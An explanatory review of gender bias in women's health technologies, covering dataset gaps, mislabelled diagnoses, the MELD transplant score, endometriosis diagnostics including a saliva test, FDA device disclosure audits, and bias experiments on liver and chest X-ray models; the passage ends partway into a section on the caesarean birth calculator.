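# Gender bias in algorithms and datasets used in women's health technologies

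## What women's health technology is and how bias gets into it

Women's health technology is software or equipment for conditions that affect only or mainly women, or that affect women differently from men. It includes technology for reproductive care for anyone who needs it. The field's boundaries are unclear. Schor, Caolo and colleagues (2026) count heart disease and Alzheimer's disease alongside ovarian cancer and postpartum depression in *Towards equitable AI for women’s health*, and they concede that their definition remains vague. They also note that not all gynaecology patients identify as women.

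Six kinds of system make up most of women's health technology. Cycle apps such as Flo use the dates of past periods to predict the next period or ovulation. Risk calculators use early information to estimate the probability of a later event. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* (Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at a Dublin maternity hospital, which predicts gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that begins in pregnancy, from 79 items available at the first antenatal visit. Diagnostic models estimate whether a patient has a disease now. *Explainable machine learning models for endometriosis diagnosis* describes an attempt to do this for endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside the womb.

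Triage tools sort patients by urgency, and *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) examines a language model performing triage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions about pregnancy or contraception in ordinary language. Screening databases determine who is invited for a test. In England, for example, the cervical screening system sends invitations to people whose doctor's surgery has registered them as female.

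Arguments about these systems often depend on what the words sex and gender mean. *Twenty years of sex and gender science in health research* (Ahmed, Becker and colleagues, 2026) defines sex as a set of biological attributes, such as chromosomes, hormones and anatomy. It defines gender as social roles, identities and expression, and the institutions that shape how people live. The two are hard to separate in real patients. A woman's heart attack may go unnoticed because her symptoms differ from men's or because a doctor took them less seriously, and a dataset seldom contains enough information to tell which.

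Health records usually combine sex and gender in a single sex marker, the field that says male or female. The entry may reflect a birth certificate, a later legal change or a clerk's assumption. Which of these it reflects matters a good deal for trans and non-binary people, whose gender differs from the sex recorded at birth.

Training data are the records, images or text from which a model learns patterns. Joshi (2024), in *Big data and AI for gender equality in health*, describes a labour risk score trained on the records of more than 200,000 deliveries. Bias is a systematic error that affects one group more than another. It can be unintentional, and it can occur even in a formula that does not use the patient's sex.

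### Justified and unjustified differences

Some differences in how a system handles women and men are medically justified. Cirillo, Catuara-Solarz and colleagues (2020), in *Sex and gender differences and biases in artificial intelligence*, call these "desirable" biases and use "undesirable" for discrimination that is unnecessary or based on poor evidence. For example, women clear the sleeping drug zolpidem more slowly than men, so in 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended separate dosing for them.

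Heart attack tests are a clearer example. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin, and laboratories set the upper limit of normal at the level that 99% of healthy people stay under. According to the *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026), this limit is lower for females and higher for males than the limit for both sexes combined. For one widely used test, *Macrotroponin Complexes and Risk of Cardiovascular Events* gives limits of 16 nanograms per litre for women and 34 for men, so a reading of 20 is above the limit for a woman but well below it for a man. In a study of 48,282 patients summarised in *Using higher cut-off values to diagnose acute myocardial infarction*, separate limits raised the number of women with detected heart injury by 42% and the number of men by 6%.

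*Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes an experiment in which a researcher named Rickman took 617 real long-term-care records, changed only the gendered words, and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described cognitive decline and fracture risk objectively in the male version, but softened the same facts into emotional sensitivity and anxiety in the female one. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such gap. Because the clinical facts were identical, physical differences between patients could not explain the change in Gemma's summaries.

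The distinction between the two cases is whether the difference makes the output more accurate for the patient, which can be hard to judge. Studies find more depression among women, but Cirillo and colleagues note that the rating scales may favour symptoms that women show more often. A model that predicts a higher risk of depression for women might be accurate, or it might reproduce a fault in the scales.

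Reviewers classify the sources of unjustified difference in various ways. Cirillo and colleagues list six, Talwar, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Sex bias consideration in healthcare machine-learning research*, list five, and da Silva, Birminghamm and colleagues (2026), in *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems*, list four. Most of the sources they describe fall into four categories: too few people from a group in the data, labels that copy earlier clinicians' judgments, one rule applied to bodies that differ, and record fields that cannot describe the patient.

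### Too few people in the data

Training adjusts a model until its average error over the training data is small. If women make up a fifth of those data, errors on women count for about a fifth of the average, and the model can score well overall while doing badly on them. Cirillo and colleagues cite a study of digital measures for Parkinson's disease in which 18.6% of participants were women. Men with the disease more often have rigid muscles, and women more often have involuntary movements and depression. It is reasonable to expect that a model trained on such a group may get better at spotting the symptoms more common in men, though this is not a measured result. Talwar and colleagues stress that the harm from underrepresenting a group depends on how much the groups differ and on how developers train the model.

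Much of the shortage goes back to medical research. After the morning-sickness drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, regulators became wary of exposing fetuses to untested drugs. In 1977 the FDA recommended keeping women who could become pregnant out of the earliest drug trials until animal studies had checked for reproductive harm and there was some evidence of benefit. According to the FDA's *Executive Summary--Gender Studies in Product Development*, this applied to any "premenopausal female capable of becoming pregnant", including women using contraception. Women could join later trials, but Kovalsky and Levitan (2026), in *Science policies and practice of including and excluding women from clinical studies*, found that many researchers read the advice as barring all women from early trials, which inform dosing.

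Concern about harming a fetus does not fully explain why women were left out of trials. The Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, which ran from 1973 to 1982, mostly tested counselling on smoking and diet along with closer treatment of blood pressure. It enrolled 12,866 men and no women. The Physicians' Health Study of the 1980s tested aspirin in 22,071 male doctors. According to *Inclusion of women in clinical trials*, the reasoning at the time was that heart disease was less common in middle-aged women, that a uniform group made for a simpler trial, and that there were few female doctors to recruit. These reasons rested on an assumption that treatments would work much the same in women.

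Over about a decade, US policy shifted toward including women in clinical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) encouraged researchers to include women from 1986, and by 1990 it wanted "compelling" reasons for leaving out either gender, according to *Women's Participation in Clinical Research*. The FDA asked for drug results by sex in 1988 and dropped its 1977 restriction in 1993, but according to *Twenty years and still counting*, it still allowed representative inclusion without requiring it. The NIH Revitalization Act of the same year made inclusion compulsory in NIH-funded clinical research. Since 2016, the NIH has also expected applicants to consider sex as a variable in animal and human studies.

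Not everyone accepts that clinical trials generally excluded women. *Inclusion of women in clinical trials* discusses work by Meinert and colleagues, who found that nearly 68% of heart disease trials had enrolled both sexes. But a trial that enrolls both sexes may still include too few women to establish whether a drug works for them, as happened in a large heart failure project around 1990, where women were about 20% of participants. Kovalsky and Levitan report that women made up 41% of participants in cardiovascular trials registered between 2017 and 2023, so the gap has narrowed but not closed. Pregnant and breastfeeding women remain scarce in trials, and *Advancing the inclusion of pregnant and lactating populations in HIV PrEP research* finds this in HIV research.

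### Labels that copy earlier judgments

More data would not help if the answers in the data were wrong. Most medical models learn from examples with an answer attached, called a label, which is often a diagnosis somebody wrote down. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) examine what happens when doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk. Untested patients have no result, and whoever prepares the data often records them as not having the disease. The less-tested group's labels then contain more missed cases, so a model trained on them can learn that the group is healthier than it is.

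Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, could measure how often probable anaemia goes unrecorded because UK Biobank, a research cohort, took blood from everyone at enrolment, whether or not a doctor wanted a test. Among participants whose haemoglobin was low enough to suggest anaemia, 62% had no record of the condition or of treatment. Models trained on recorded diagnoses to pick out such people for testing found 29% fewer of them than models trained on the blood results. Some of the missing records may reflect a sensible decision to leave a borderline value alone, and the study could not fully separate these cases from oversights.

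In the same study, the model found 23% of men with unrecorded anaemia after the switch to blood results, up from 12%. A model that copies clinicians' judgments harms whichever group they overlooked, and for some conditions that will be men.

Wrong labels for a group do not always lead to wrong predictions for it. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment on medical images in which a random 25% of one group's positive cases were relabelled as negative. Accuracy for the mislabelled group mostly recovered, because the models could learn what the disease looks like from the other group's correct labels. How well this works depends on how easily a model can tell the groups apart. In one dataset split by sex, accuracy fell significantly for the group whose labels were correct, probably because the model had learned a separate rule for each group and so had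 fewer examples to learn each rule from.

Language models learn past human judgments from the text they are trained on. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* describes a model that rated women as less urgent than men with the same symptoms after diagnosing the women with unexplained raised pressure inside the skull, a condition doctors associate with young women. The paper attributes this difference to the training data. That is plausible, since studies of doctors show a similar pattern, but the model's answers alone cannot prove it.

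### One rule for different bodies

A formula can be unfair even with perfect data and correct labels. Since 2002 the United States has ranked people waiting for a liver transplant by a score called MELD, which uses routine blood tests to predict three-month survival. One of the tests measures creatinine, a waste product that muscles make and kidneys clear. Women have less muscle on average, so a woman with the same creatinine level as a man tends to have weaker kidneys.

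*Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* reports that among German liver recipients who were not on dialysis, women had lower creatinine than men (0.94 against 1.04 milligrams per decilitre) but worse estimated kidney function (52 against 69 millilitres per minute). A score that uses creatinine the same way for everyone therefore rates such women as less ill than they are.

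In July 2023 the United States moved to a version of the score that adds 1.33 points for women. Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, compared survival over 180 days on the waiting list before and after the change. Survival fell from 92.9% to 92.3% for women and from 93.9% to 92.8% for men, and they conclude that the change failed to close the gap. "Failed" may be a little strong, since the raw difference roughly halved and the comparison covers only about a year of new listings on either side. Still, women remained at a disadvantage, and no correction for creatinine addresses women's generally smaller body size, which makes it harder to find a donor liver that fits.

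### Fields that cannot describe the patient

A score that adds points for women needs a rule for who counts as a woman. To address this, the US transplant network replaced its "Gender" field with "Birth sex" and added a second field for the sex to use in the score. Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Reply*, found that the two entries differed for 96 of 28,479 new candidates. Trans men seemed to do worse than trans women, but the groups had only 45 and 51 people, and the difference in their waiting times could easily be due to chance.

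The score requires information about muscle and kidneys, but the sex field records only male or female. A trans man who has taken testosterone for years may fit neither setting well. The same mismatch arises wherever a system uses the sex marker to infer a fact about the body, such as whether a person has a cervix to screen.

Many records have no usable field for gender, so researchers infer it from diagnosis codes, hormone prescriptions and surgery. *When algorithms infer gender* argues that this method finds only people whose care follows a predictable, codable pattern. The algorithm misses people who never sought such treatment.

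### What an overall figure hides

Tests of these systems often use three measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test or model correctly identifies. The false-negative rate is the share it misses, or one minus the sensitivity. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten people given a 10% risk will go on to have the outcome.

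Suppose that 80 men and 20 women have a disease, and that a model detects it in 90% of the men and 60% of the women.

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Found by the model | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Missed by the model | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% | 16% |

A developer could accurately report an overall detection rate of 84% even though a woman with the disease is four times as likely as a man to go undetected. A list of the missed patients would also look balanced, with eight women and eight men, unless the reader remembered how few of the patients were women.

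Calibration can mislead in the same way. If a model assigns a 10% risk to each of 80 men and 20 women, and six of the men and four of the women fall ill, its predictions match the overall rate exactly. But the actual rate was 7.5% among the men and 20% among the women, so the model underestimated the women's risk by half.

The remedy is to measure the errors separately for each group, which is called a subgroup test. These tests are still rare in some fields. Talwar and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on models for rheumatoid arthritis, and three split their results by sex. A subgroup test also needs enough people. With only 20 women, a measured sensitivity of 60% is compatible with a true value from about 36% to 81%.

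### Conditions with no male comparison

A bias test that compares women with men works only for conditions that both can have. Only someone who is pregnant can develop gestational diabetes, and only someone with ovaries can develop ovarian cancer, so there is no male error rate to compare with the female one. Talwar and colleagues excluded two studies from their review because every participant was female. That makes sense for a review of sex gaps, but it also shows how women-only conditions get left out of that kind of research.

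A model for such a condition can fail a large share of patients without showing a gap between groups. About 75% of people with endometriosis report an earlier misdiagnosis, and the average diagnostic delay is 8.6 years, according to *Explainable machine learning models for endometriosis diagnosis*. Surgery has long been the standard way to confirm the disease, and surgeons operate mainly on people who already seem likely to have it. In *The problem with the ‘truth’*, Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues (2026) expect models trained on existing data to learn "investigation-worthy" disease and to be least certain on early or unusual cases. A second group with sound labels helped in the experiment with mislabelled images, but there is no such group here because all the labels come from the same overlooked patients.

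Researchers can compare women's data with something other than men's. Germaine and colleagues checked their hospital's main records against the diabetes team's separate list of laboratory-confirmed cases. Of the 3,952 patients on that list, 564 had no gestational diabetes recorded in the main records, a false-negative rate of 14.3%. These errors harmed the evaluation of the risk model more than the model itself. Correcting the labels before training barely changed the model, but testing it against the uncorrected labels cut its average precision, a measure of how well true cases cluster among the highest predicted risks, from 0.450 to 0.395.

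The other option is to compare groups of patients who share the condition. A study can compare them by age or ethnicity, or test whether a pregnancy model works as well for trans men as for women. Neither method can show that a disease would have had better tools if men got it too. Testing that claim would require comparing research funding or years to diagnosis across diseases, and diseases differ in too many other ways for this to isolate the effect of gender.

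## Who is in the data: counts of datasets, studies and approved devices

Counting is the easiest way to look for bias because it doesn't require access to a working model. Researchers have counted the datasets available to developers, the patients in individual studies, and the approved devices whose makers report whom they tested.

### Datasets that developers can obtain

Schor and colleagues identified 84 data sources that researchers can download or apply for to develop women's health AI. Ten are biobanks, which hold samples and health records from large groups of volunteers, and 74 are data repositories. Anyone can use 47 of the repositories. All ten biobanks require an application, and some charge fees.

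Cancer accounts for 26 of the 84 sources, and other gynaecological conditions are much less well represented. The team found three accessible collections of gynaecological images that researchers have used for AI, all of them transvaginal ultrasound scans. It found no accessible images specifically useful for endometriosis, or for adenomyosis, in which similar tissue grows into the muscle of the womb. Yet clinicians worldwide use imaging first when they suspect these conditions.

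Accessible data on menstrual cycles were also missing. App companies hold most of these records. Flo accepts data requests from researchers, but it does not publish how to apply or how long a decision takes.

The list has more than a dozen entries on maternal health, so the subject looks better covered, but at least five of them record the fetus's heartbeat or ultrasound image. The team found no dataset on inequalities in maternal health and no large open dataset representing women in the global south. Smaller ones exist, including heart failure records from Pakistan and a survey of postnatal depression in a South African community. UK Biobank has about 273,000 women, most of them white British.

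These results depend heavily on how the researchers searched. They listed the datasets they had used themselves, then added four more from an anonymous questionnaire sent through a UK academic network for AI in women's health. They left out private data, data of unknown origin and datasets attached to a single paper. The search was not systematic, and they accept that some of the missing data may exist. Cancer's large share could partly reflect what the researchers and their colleagues work on. The shortage of menstrual data is a firmer finding, because clinics do not routinely record cycles and the companies that do record them keep the data private.

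A count of sources also doesn't show their size. OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers analyse the health records of more than 58 million people in England, counts as one source, and so does a set of annotated ovary scans. The OpenSAFELY records must include many women with endometriosis, but they show a diagnosis only where a doctor made one, so the missed and late diagnoses described earlier affect them too.

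### Endometriosis: many measurements, few patients

Without a large shared dataset, endometriosis researchers have mostly recruited their own patients. *Clinical use of artificial intelligence in endometriosis*, a 2022 review of 36 studies, found samples ranging from 26 to 1,396 patients, averaging 245. AlgorithmWatch's *(When) Will AI Improve Women's Health?* (2025) cites a 2024 study that found models with 100 patient features, such as age or the level of a molecule in the blood, being tested on fewer than 100 cases. AlgorithmWatch adds that reliable results typically require at least 1,000 cases. That is a rough guide, since the number needed depends on how many features a model uses and how strongly they relate to the disease.

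The danger is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data that do not hold for other patients. Suppose a developer has data on 80 patients, with 100 features for each. A simple model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the developer can adjust 100 weights to match only 80 diagnoses. Some set of weights will almost always match every diagnosis, even if the features are random numbers, but a model fitted to random numbers will do no better than guessing on new patients.

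Developers guard against this with cross-validation, which means repeatedly training a model on some of the patients and testing it on the rest. This helps, but the test patients still come from the same clinics as the training patients. The results are also still somewhat too optimistic if a developer tries many models and reports the best one.

A large training set does not make up for a small validation set. *Machine learning algorithms as new screening approach for patients with endometriosis* describes models that predict the disease from symptoms and medical history. Their developers trained them on 1,734 patients and validated them on 100. *Emerging Pathways to Non-Invasive Diagnosis in Endometriosis* reports a specificity of 0 to 80% for these models. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom a model correctly clears, so a model at 0% wrongly flags every woman who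 does not have it.

The same review lists another symptom-based model that separated patients from non-patients fairly well when the disease was advanced (a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For disease at any stage, it scored 0.68. The lower score would fit with early cases being harder to recognise, though symptoms may be less informative in early disease.

### The Endotest

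The Ziwig Endotest is a French saliva test for endometriosis sold in several European countries. It measures microRNAs, short molecules that help control which genes are active. The study behind it, *Salivary MicroRNA Signature for Diagnosis of Endometriosis*, collected saliva in 2021 from 200 women with chronic pelvic pain, 153 with endometriosis and 47 without. The researchers identified 2,561 known microRNAs in the samples and used a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to select 109 of them as the signature of the disease.

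Testing so many candidates in so few women gave good reason to doubt the signature. Even if none of the 2,561 microRNAs were related to endometriosis, about 128 would appear to differ between the two groups at the usual 5% threshold. In internal cross-validation, the signature had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 100%. But the specificity was measured on only 47 women without endometriosis, so the true figure could be about 92%.

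The endometriosis diagnoses were of mixed quality. In an expert letter, the Swiss gynaecology society SGGG (2025) notes that 45.8% came from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and the rest from laparoscopy (keyhole surgery).

The developers then reused the same 200 women for narrower questions. *Salivary miRNAs in the diagnosis of endometriosis* (Messinis et al., 2026) describes one signature for infertility linked to endometriosis, based on 36 infertile women, and another for superficial disease, based on 16. In both cases the best model had 100% sensitivity and specificity. With so few patients, overfitting could easily produce a perfect score, particularly when the score comes from the best of several models.

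*Validation of a Salivary miRNA Signature of Endometriosis* (2023) reported interim results for the main signature in another 200 women, recruited at five French centres. Sensitivity was 96.2% and specificity 95.1%. In August 2025 AlgorithmWatch criticised the small sample and the requirement that participants speak good French, and it knew of no large follow-up.

*Validation of a Saliva Micro–RNA Signature for Endometriosis* (Bendifallah, Roman and colleagues, 2025) followed two months later and reported on 971 women aged 18 to 43, including the 200 from the interim analysis. The test had a sensitivity of 97.3% and a specificity of 94.1%, and the staff who classified the saliva samples did not know the women's diagnoses. A signature based on chance patterns would have failed on this many new patients, so overfitting can no longer explain the test's accuracy.

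The remaining doubts concern who those 971 women were. They all had symptoms that suggested endometriosis, and 77% turned out to have it. That proportion affects how far a patient can trust a positive result. In the study, 98.2% of women with a positive result had the disease. Salido-Guadarrama, Cruz-Orozco and colleagues (2026), in *Translational Assessment of Omics Approaches in Endometriosis*, calculated that this would fall to 87.6% in a group where 30% had the disease. At 10%, roughly the rate among women of reproductive age, the same calculation gives 65%, so about one positive result in three would be wrong. Even this figure assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in milder cases, which may not be true.

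The women diagnosed without surgery also had disease visible on a scan. Every woman in the comparison group had symptoms that had already led a surgeon to perform a laparoscopy. Neither group very closely resembles teenagers who see a family doctor about painful periods.

All 17 hospitals were in France. Ziwig (2025) called the study "independent" in a December press release, but Ziwig paid for it. Salido-Guadarrama and colleagues do not count it as independent validation, because the test's developers led the work and no outside group has repeated it. They also found no separate accuracy figures for women taking hormones, although many women with these symptoms take them.

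According to Messinis and colleagues, research groups in Austria, Italy, China and Russia have also looked for microRNAs in saliva. Each group tested saliva from 12 to 52 women. Three groups proposed different individual markers, and the Chinese group found none in saliva worth proposing.

An accurate test may still do little for patients. France's health technology agency, the Haute Autorité de Santé, assessed the Endotest in January 2024 and concluded that the manufacturer's data did not show a benefit to patients' care, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien. The agency recommended temporary funding while researchers gathered more evidence, and France began paying for the test in February 2025. The scheme covers 25,000 women. According to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien (2025), the first 2,500 were to join a clinical trial, and the agency would give its final opinion after the results. According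 to a registry entry from Ziwig, the funding widened at the end of December 2025 to the other 22,500, who are not in the trial.

### What device makers disclose

The FDA publishes a list of the AI medical devices it has authorised, with a summary for most of them, so auditors can count how many summaries mention sex. In an early count in 2021, the health news outlet STAT looked at more than 160 products, according to Kenward's account for the Society for Women's Health Research. STAT found that 73 manufacturers had disclosed the data they used to validate their products, and 13 of those manufacturers gave a breakdown by gender.

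Three more audits followed. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices cleared up to 2023. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined all 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. The most recent, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, appeared in December 2025 and covered the 168 devices authorised during 2024.

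| Audit | Devices covered | What the auditors looked for | How many had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAT, as told by Kenward | 73 manufacturers that disclosed validation data | Breakdown by gender | 13 (18%) |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 691 cleared from 1995 to 2023 | Assessment of bias by sex | 49 (7%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | 505 with a reported clinical study, out of 903 | Information on sex subgroups | 145 (29%) |
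| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* | 168 authorised in 2024 | Any data on sex | 73 (43%) |

Disclosure may well have improved, but the figures in the last column are not directly comparable because the auditors counted different things and used different denominators. A manufacturer that states how many women took part has supplied data on sex, but that number doesn't show how often the device misses disease in women. The 145 devices in Windecker and colleagues' audit come to 16% when counted as a share of all 903 devices.

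A manufacturer whose public summary reports no subgroup test may still have run one and left it out, or shown the results only to the regulator. But 218 of the 903 summaries stated that the manufacturer had done no clinical performance study, so there were no clinical results to break down by subgroup. About 97% of the devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already authorised. This route does not always require clinical testing.

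Few of these devices can have come through obstetrics and gynaecology, because Windecker and colleagues counted 41 devices in a group that combined that specialty with dentistry, orthopaedics and eight other fields. Breast imaging products mostly fall under radiology. For devices that only women use, the figures on race and ethnicity matter more than those on sex. STAT found ten products cleared for breast imaging, one of which had disclosed the racial make-up of its validation data. Of the 168 summaries for devices authorised in 2024, 26 reported race or ethnicity.

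### Whether trans and non-binary people can be counted

Researchers can count trans and non-binary people in a dataset only if it records both gender and sex at birth. Schor and colleagues had difficulty finding information on gender in the datasets they mapped or in the accompanying descriptions, and they list trans populations among the gaps. Talwar and colleagues, who reviewed models for rheumatoid arthritis, found that papers rarely distinguished sex from gender, so they had to assume that the recorded sex was biological sex or that every participant was cisgender (had a gender matching the sex recorded at birth).

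Better forms would solve only part of the problem, because a typical study would still include few trans people. In the US transplant records described earlier, the two sex entries differed for about one liver candidate in 300. The median study in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* had 300 participants. At the transplant network's rate, a study of that size would include about one person whose entries differed, and a developer would need about 30,000 participants to find 100. The share of trans people among patients may well be higher, but a study of ordinary size would still include too few to measure a model's errors among them.

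Large government surveys and pooled records are the obvious place to find enough people to study by gender identity. But Executive Order 14168, which President Trump signed on 20 January 2025, requires federal forms that ask for a person's sex to offer only male or female and bars them from requesting gender identity. At the end of that month, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took down health web pages and datasets in response. On 11 February, a federal judge ordered health agencies to restore pages and data temporarily while a lawsuit by doctors continued.

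If a survey has stopped asking about gender identity, restoring its old files lets researchers study trans people's health in earlier years but not in later ones. Researchers also lose the totals they would need to judge whether a hospital's dataset contains fewer trans patients than it should.

### Rheumatoid arthritis: plenty of women, few checks

About 70% of people with rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints, are women. In the 52 papers that Talwar and colleagues reviewed, women made up 74% of participants on average. The research therefore represents women well by head count, although a head count can miss other problems.

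Yet 42 of the papers did not mention possible sex bias at any stage, from the training data to the analysis, and none tried to correct for it. The included papers may even be the more careful ones, because the reviewers had excluded another 40 that did not report the sex of their patients. Papers with better methods overall were no more likely to consider the issue.

A dataset can include enough women and still contain flawed measurements. Many of the models predict a disease activity score, which often includes a blood test for inflammation called the erythrocyte sedimentation rate. Two of the papers suggested that women are less likely than men to count as being in remission when doctors use this test. Women also tend to report more pain. Nobody has fully separated faults in the scores from real differences in the disease between women and men, and recruiting more women would not do so.

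In *Bias in machine learning applications to address non-communicable diseases at a population-level*, Birdi, Rabet and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 studies of conditions such as diabetes, heart disease and dementia. Few developers had tried to reduce bias of any kind, and their efforts mostly concerned sex. A team in New Zealand, for example, built separate models of cardiovascular risk for women and men. Sex may therefore get more attention than ethnicity or income, although the review's search ended in March 2022 and practice could have changed since.

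Counting the women and men in a dataset does not show how well a model works for each sex, as one of the arthritis studies that split its results by sex illustrates. Its model looked for inflamed joints in heat images of 117 women and 29 men. The developers scored it by how often it ranked a patient with inflammation above one without. The score was 0.83 for men and 0.77 for women, so the model appeared to do slightly better on men, even though the study had only a quarter as many of them. With so few men, their true score could lie anywhere from 0.67 to 0.99, so the study does not establish which sex the model served better.

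A count can show that a group is missing from the data, or that a manufacturer has published nothing about that group. Researchers need to test a model on enough patients from the group to learn whether it makes more mistakes on them, and to follow those patients afterwards to learn whether any were harmed.

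## Prediction models tested on different groups of patients

In two experiments, from 2020 and 2022, researchers tested models separately on women and men. The models are now old, so their error rates are no guide to current products. But both teams also changed the training data to see whether the gap between women and men would close, and those results are still useful.

### Liver disease: four models and three attempted fixes

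The Indian Liver Patient Dataset is a public file of blood results from 441 men and 142 women. Researchers have used it widely to build models that predict liver disease, and they typically report that their models classify more than 70% of patients correctly. But 416 of the 583 patients have liver disease, so labelling every patient as ill would be correct 71% of the time.

Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, rebuilt four common types of model from these data and counted errors separately for each sex, which earlier studies of the dataset had not done. They trained each model on 70% of the records, tested it on the other 30%, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

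All four models used blood results, and all missed a larger share of ill women than of ill men. The gap in the false-negative rate was 24 percentage points for logistic regression, 21 for a random forest, 19 for naive Bayes and under 3 for a support vector machine. Earlier papers had rated logistic regression and random forests the most effective on this dataset.

A developer who compared only overall accuracy might have missed the problem and concluded that the logistic regression model favoured women. It was correct slightly more often for women (73.3%) than for men (70.5%) because it produced far fewer false positives for women.

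The dataset includes only 92 women with liver disease, so the gap between the sexes has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. Repeating the split 100 times does not shrink that margin, because every split draws on the same 92 women. Gaps of around 20 points are too large to attribute to chance, but the support vector machine's small gap could easily be noise.

Straw and Wu then tried to close the gap. They trained the models on equal numbers of women and men, then on only the five most informative items in each record, and finally with both changes. The table shows how many percentage points higher each model's false-negative rate was for women than for men.

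| Type of model | No fix | Equal numbers | Five items only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 21.0 | 12.9 | 18.2 | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression | 24.1 | 29.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 |
| Support vector machine | 2.6 | −4.6 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Naive Bayes | 19.3 | 19.8 | 18.5 | 22.8 |

Using equal numbers of women and men cut the random forest's gap by more than a third but widened the gap for logistic regression. It reversed the gap for the support vector machine, which then missed slightly more of the men. Using five items did little to narrow the gap in three of the models and created a large one in the support vector machine. Straw and Wu conclude that developers may need a different fix for each type of model.

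The women they added probably explain part of this. They had no more real women to recruit, so they used SMOTE, a method that creates artificial patients by blending the records of similar real ones. This raised the number of women to 595, but 408 of them were healthy. In the original data, 65% of the women had liver disease. In the balanced data, 31% did, compared with 54% of the men. A model could learn from this that being a woman makes liver disease unlikely. When Straw and Wu ranked the items in the balanced data by usefulness, sex was among the top two.

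Logistic regression would be especially vulnerable to this. In its usual form, it gives each blood test one weight for everybody, so it can only raise or lower all women's scores by the same amount. A random forest can use different cut-offs for women and men on each test, which may be why it benefited from the same data.

Artificial patients also contain no new information about how liver disease looks in women, which matters because the useful tests seemed to differ by sex. Relative to the other tests, the liver enzymes ALT and AST tracked the disease more closely in women than in men, while the protein albumin tracked it more closely in men.

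Balancing raised the accuracy of all four models by three or four points. But Straw and Wu seem to have created the artificial patients before splitting the data. If so, some test patients were blends of patients the models had trained on, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

### Chest X-rays with more and fewer women

Two years earlier, in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) had varied the proportion of women and men in data from real patients. They used 112,120 chest X-rays released by the NIH and labelled for 14 conditions, such as pneumonia and collapsed lung. They trained a neural network on sets in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the images came from women, and tested each version on women and men separately.

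The training sets were all the same size, and the team kept the number of images of each disease equal for women and men. They ran the experiment on 20 random splits, then checked the results with two other network designs and a second collection of 224,316 images. They scored the networks by AUC, the ranking score the arthritis researchers also used for their heat images.

Networks trained on only one sex did worse on the other. Averaged over all the diseases, performance on the smaller group was also significantly lower when that group supplied 25% of the images, close to women's 24% share of the liver dataset. A network trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on each sex as a network trained on that sex alone.

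The last result is relevant to whether women need separate models. The women-only network was trained on twice as many images of women as the balanced one, yet it was not significantly better at diagnosing them. Images of men must have been nearly as useful as the extra images of women. A hospital that built a separate model for each sex would also have to divide its patient data between them, leaving less training data for each.

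Pooling data from both sexes may help less in some tasks. In the experiment with mislabelled images, one model seemed to learn a separate rule for each sex.

Balancing probably worked better on the X-rays than on the liver data because the added women were real patients. The networks learned from their images what disease looks like in a woman's chest. *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches* suggests that networks could otherwise mistake body size, breast tissue or a different posture for signs of illness. Disease was also equally common among the women and the men in the training sets, so the networks could not use sex to predict disease.

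Software had extracted the image labels from radiologists' reports. If radiologists overlooked a disease more often in women, the missed cases would be mislabeled in both the training and the test images, and Larrazabal and colleagues could not have detected the error.

### The calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean

American researchers studying tools used only in reproductive care have often compared groups of women by race and ethnicity. The most disputed of these tools is a calculator for women who have had a caesarean. It estimates the chance that a woman will succeed if she tries to give birth vaginally instead of planning another caesarean.

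The Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units (MFMU) Network, a group of NIH-funded research hospitals, published *Development of a nomogram for prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* in 2007. The developers fitted a logistic regression to data from 7,660 women at 19 academic hospitals who had attempted labour after one caesarean. The model used each woman's age, body mass index, ethnicity, any previous vaginal births, and whether the reason for her caesarean might recur.

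A woman identified as Black or Hispanic got a lower score than a White woman with the same history. *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* (Kimani, 2024) gives a sample patient whose predicted chance of success falls from 64.5% to 48.2% when the race term is included.

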